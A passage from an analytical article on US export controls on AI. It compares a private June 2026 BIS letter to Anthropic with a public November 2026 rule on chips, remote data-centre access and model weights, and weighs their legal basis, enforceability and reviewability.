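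Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient or its parent is American. But it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering the rule. American officials can at least inspect data centres there, but the omission is hard to reconcile with a policy of denying Chinese companies computing power.

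It is doubtful that BIS can enforce all this. Checking the customers of data centres around the world takes many investigators, and in July the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

### How firm the November rule's legal basis is

The rule also has a problem of legal authority, though a smaller one than the letter had. Chips are clearly items, they are exported, and BIS has long set conditions on what happens to items after export. A seller that knowingly supplies a data centre for a forbidden use is the kind of party export law often targets.

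The rule's legal basis is doubtful for operators that already have their chips. When they rent out computing power, no item changes hands, and BIS said in its own cloud advice that the regulations did not cover this service. For the rule, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within the foreign country. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule, and notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

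BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted chip exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and the bureau now interprets those words to cover a Chinese company that rents more than half the computing power of a data centre in another country. It urges companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Those companies can fairly object that the wording did not clearly mean this and that the bureau had said for years that computing services were outside its remit.

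### Letter and rule compared

| | June 2026 letter | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Took effect the day Anthropic received it | Took effect 18 months after BIS promised a replacement |
| Notice | None, and the text was private | Public text three days before it took effect |
| Precision | Two models, all foreign persons, no technical test | Listed chips, a numerical threshold and listed countries |
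| Reviewability | Withdrawn before any ruling | In force, public and open to comment until 19 January 2027 |

Speed is the letter's one clear advantage, and it matters if officials believe that a model on sale can help an enemy break into American networks. A rule that takes eighteen months would then come too late. But disagreement within the government, not procedure, caused most of the rule's delay. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule. Once the officials had agreed, the rule took effect within days, because BIS could issue it first and take comments later.

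The rule therefore gave companies little notice, and the reading of the 2023 rule gave them none. Still, every chip seller can read the same text and work out whether it needs a licence. Anthropic, by contrast, could not learn from the June letter what it had to fix, and OpenAI could not learn whether its models were next. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler, answering another member, said that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security.

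He also warned that the bureau can restrict the models of developers that ignore the voluntary process in the June executive order, according to S&P Global. Unpredictable letters are more useful for pressuring developers to take part than a published standard would be, because a company that met the standard could safely refuse the government's other requests.

The rule is easier to challenge in court than the letter, though the difference is smaller than it looks. Section 4821 limits challenges to both, and a company that depends on BIS for licences will hesitate to sue over either. But the rule stays in force, so any of the many companies it affects can bring a case, and a judge can see from the public comments what the bureau was told. Congress can also use its fast-track procedure against a rule, which it could not have done against the letter. The November rule still lets the bureau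 send is-informed letters, which are quicker, about particular shipments to data centres.

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and so removed the only control-list entry for model weights. Five months earlier, BIS had treated mere use of a model as an export. If the imaginary company copied its weights to Ireland today, the control list would not require a licence, but the rules on dangerous uses and users would still apply.

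Mayer Brown suggests a middle course between a letter and a full rule. BIS could put models above stated technical limits in a holding category on its control list, which would treat every developer alike and could take effect quickly. This would help resolve whether a model is technology, but not whether API access is an export. The Remote Access Security Act might have settled the second question, but it had not become law by mid-November.
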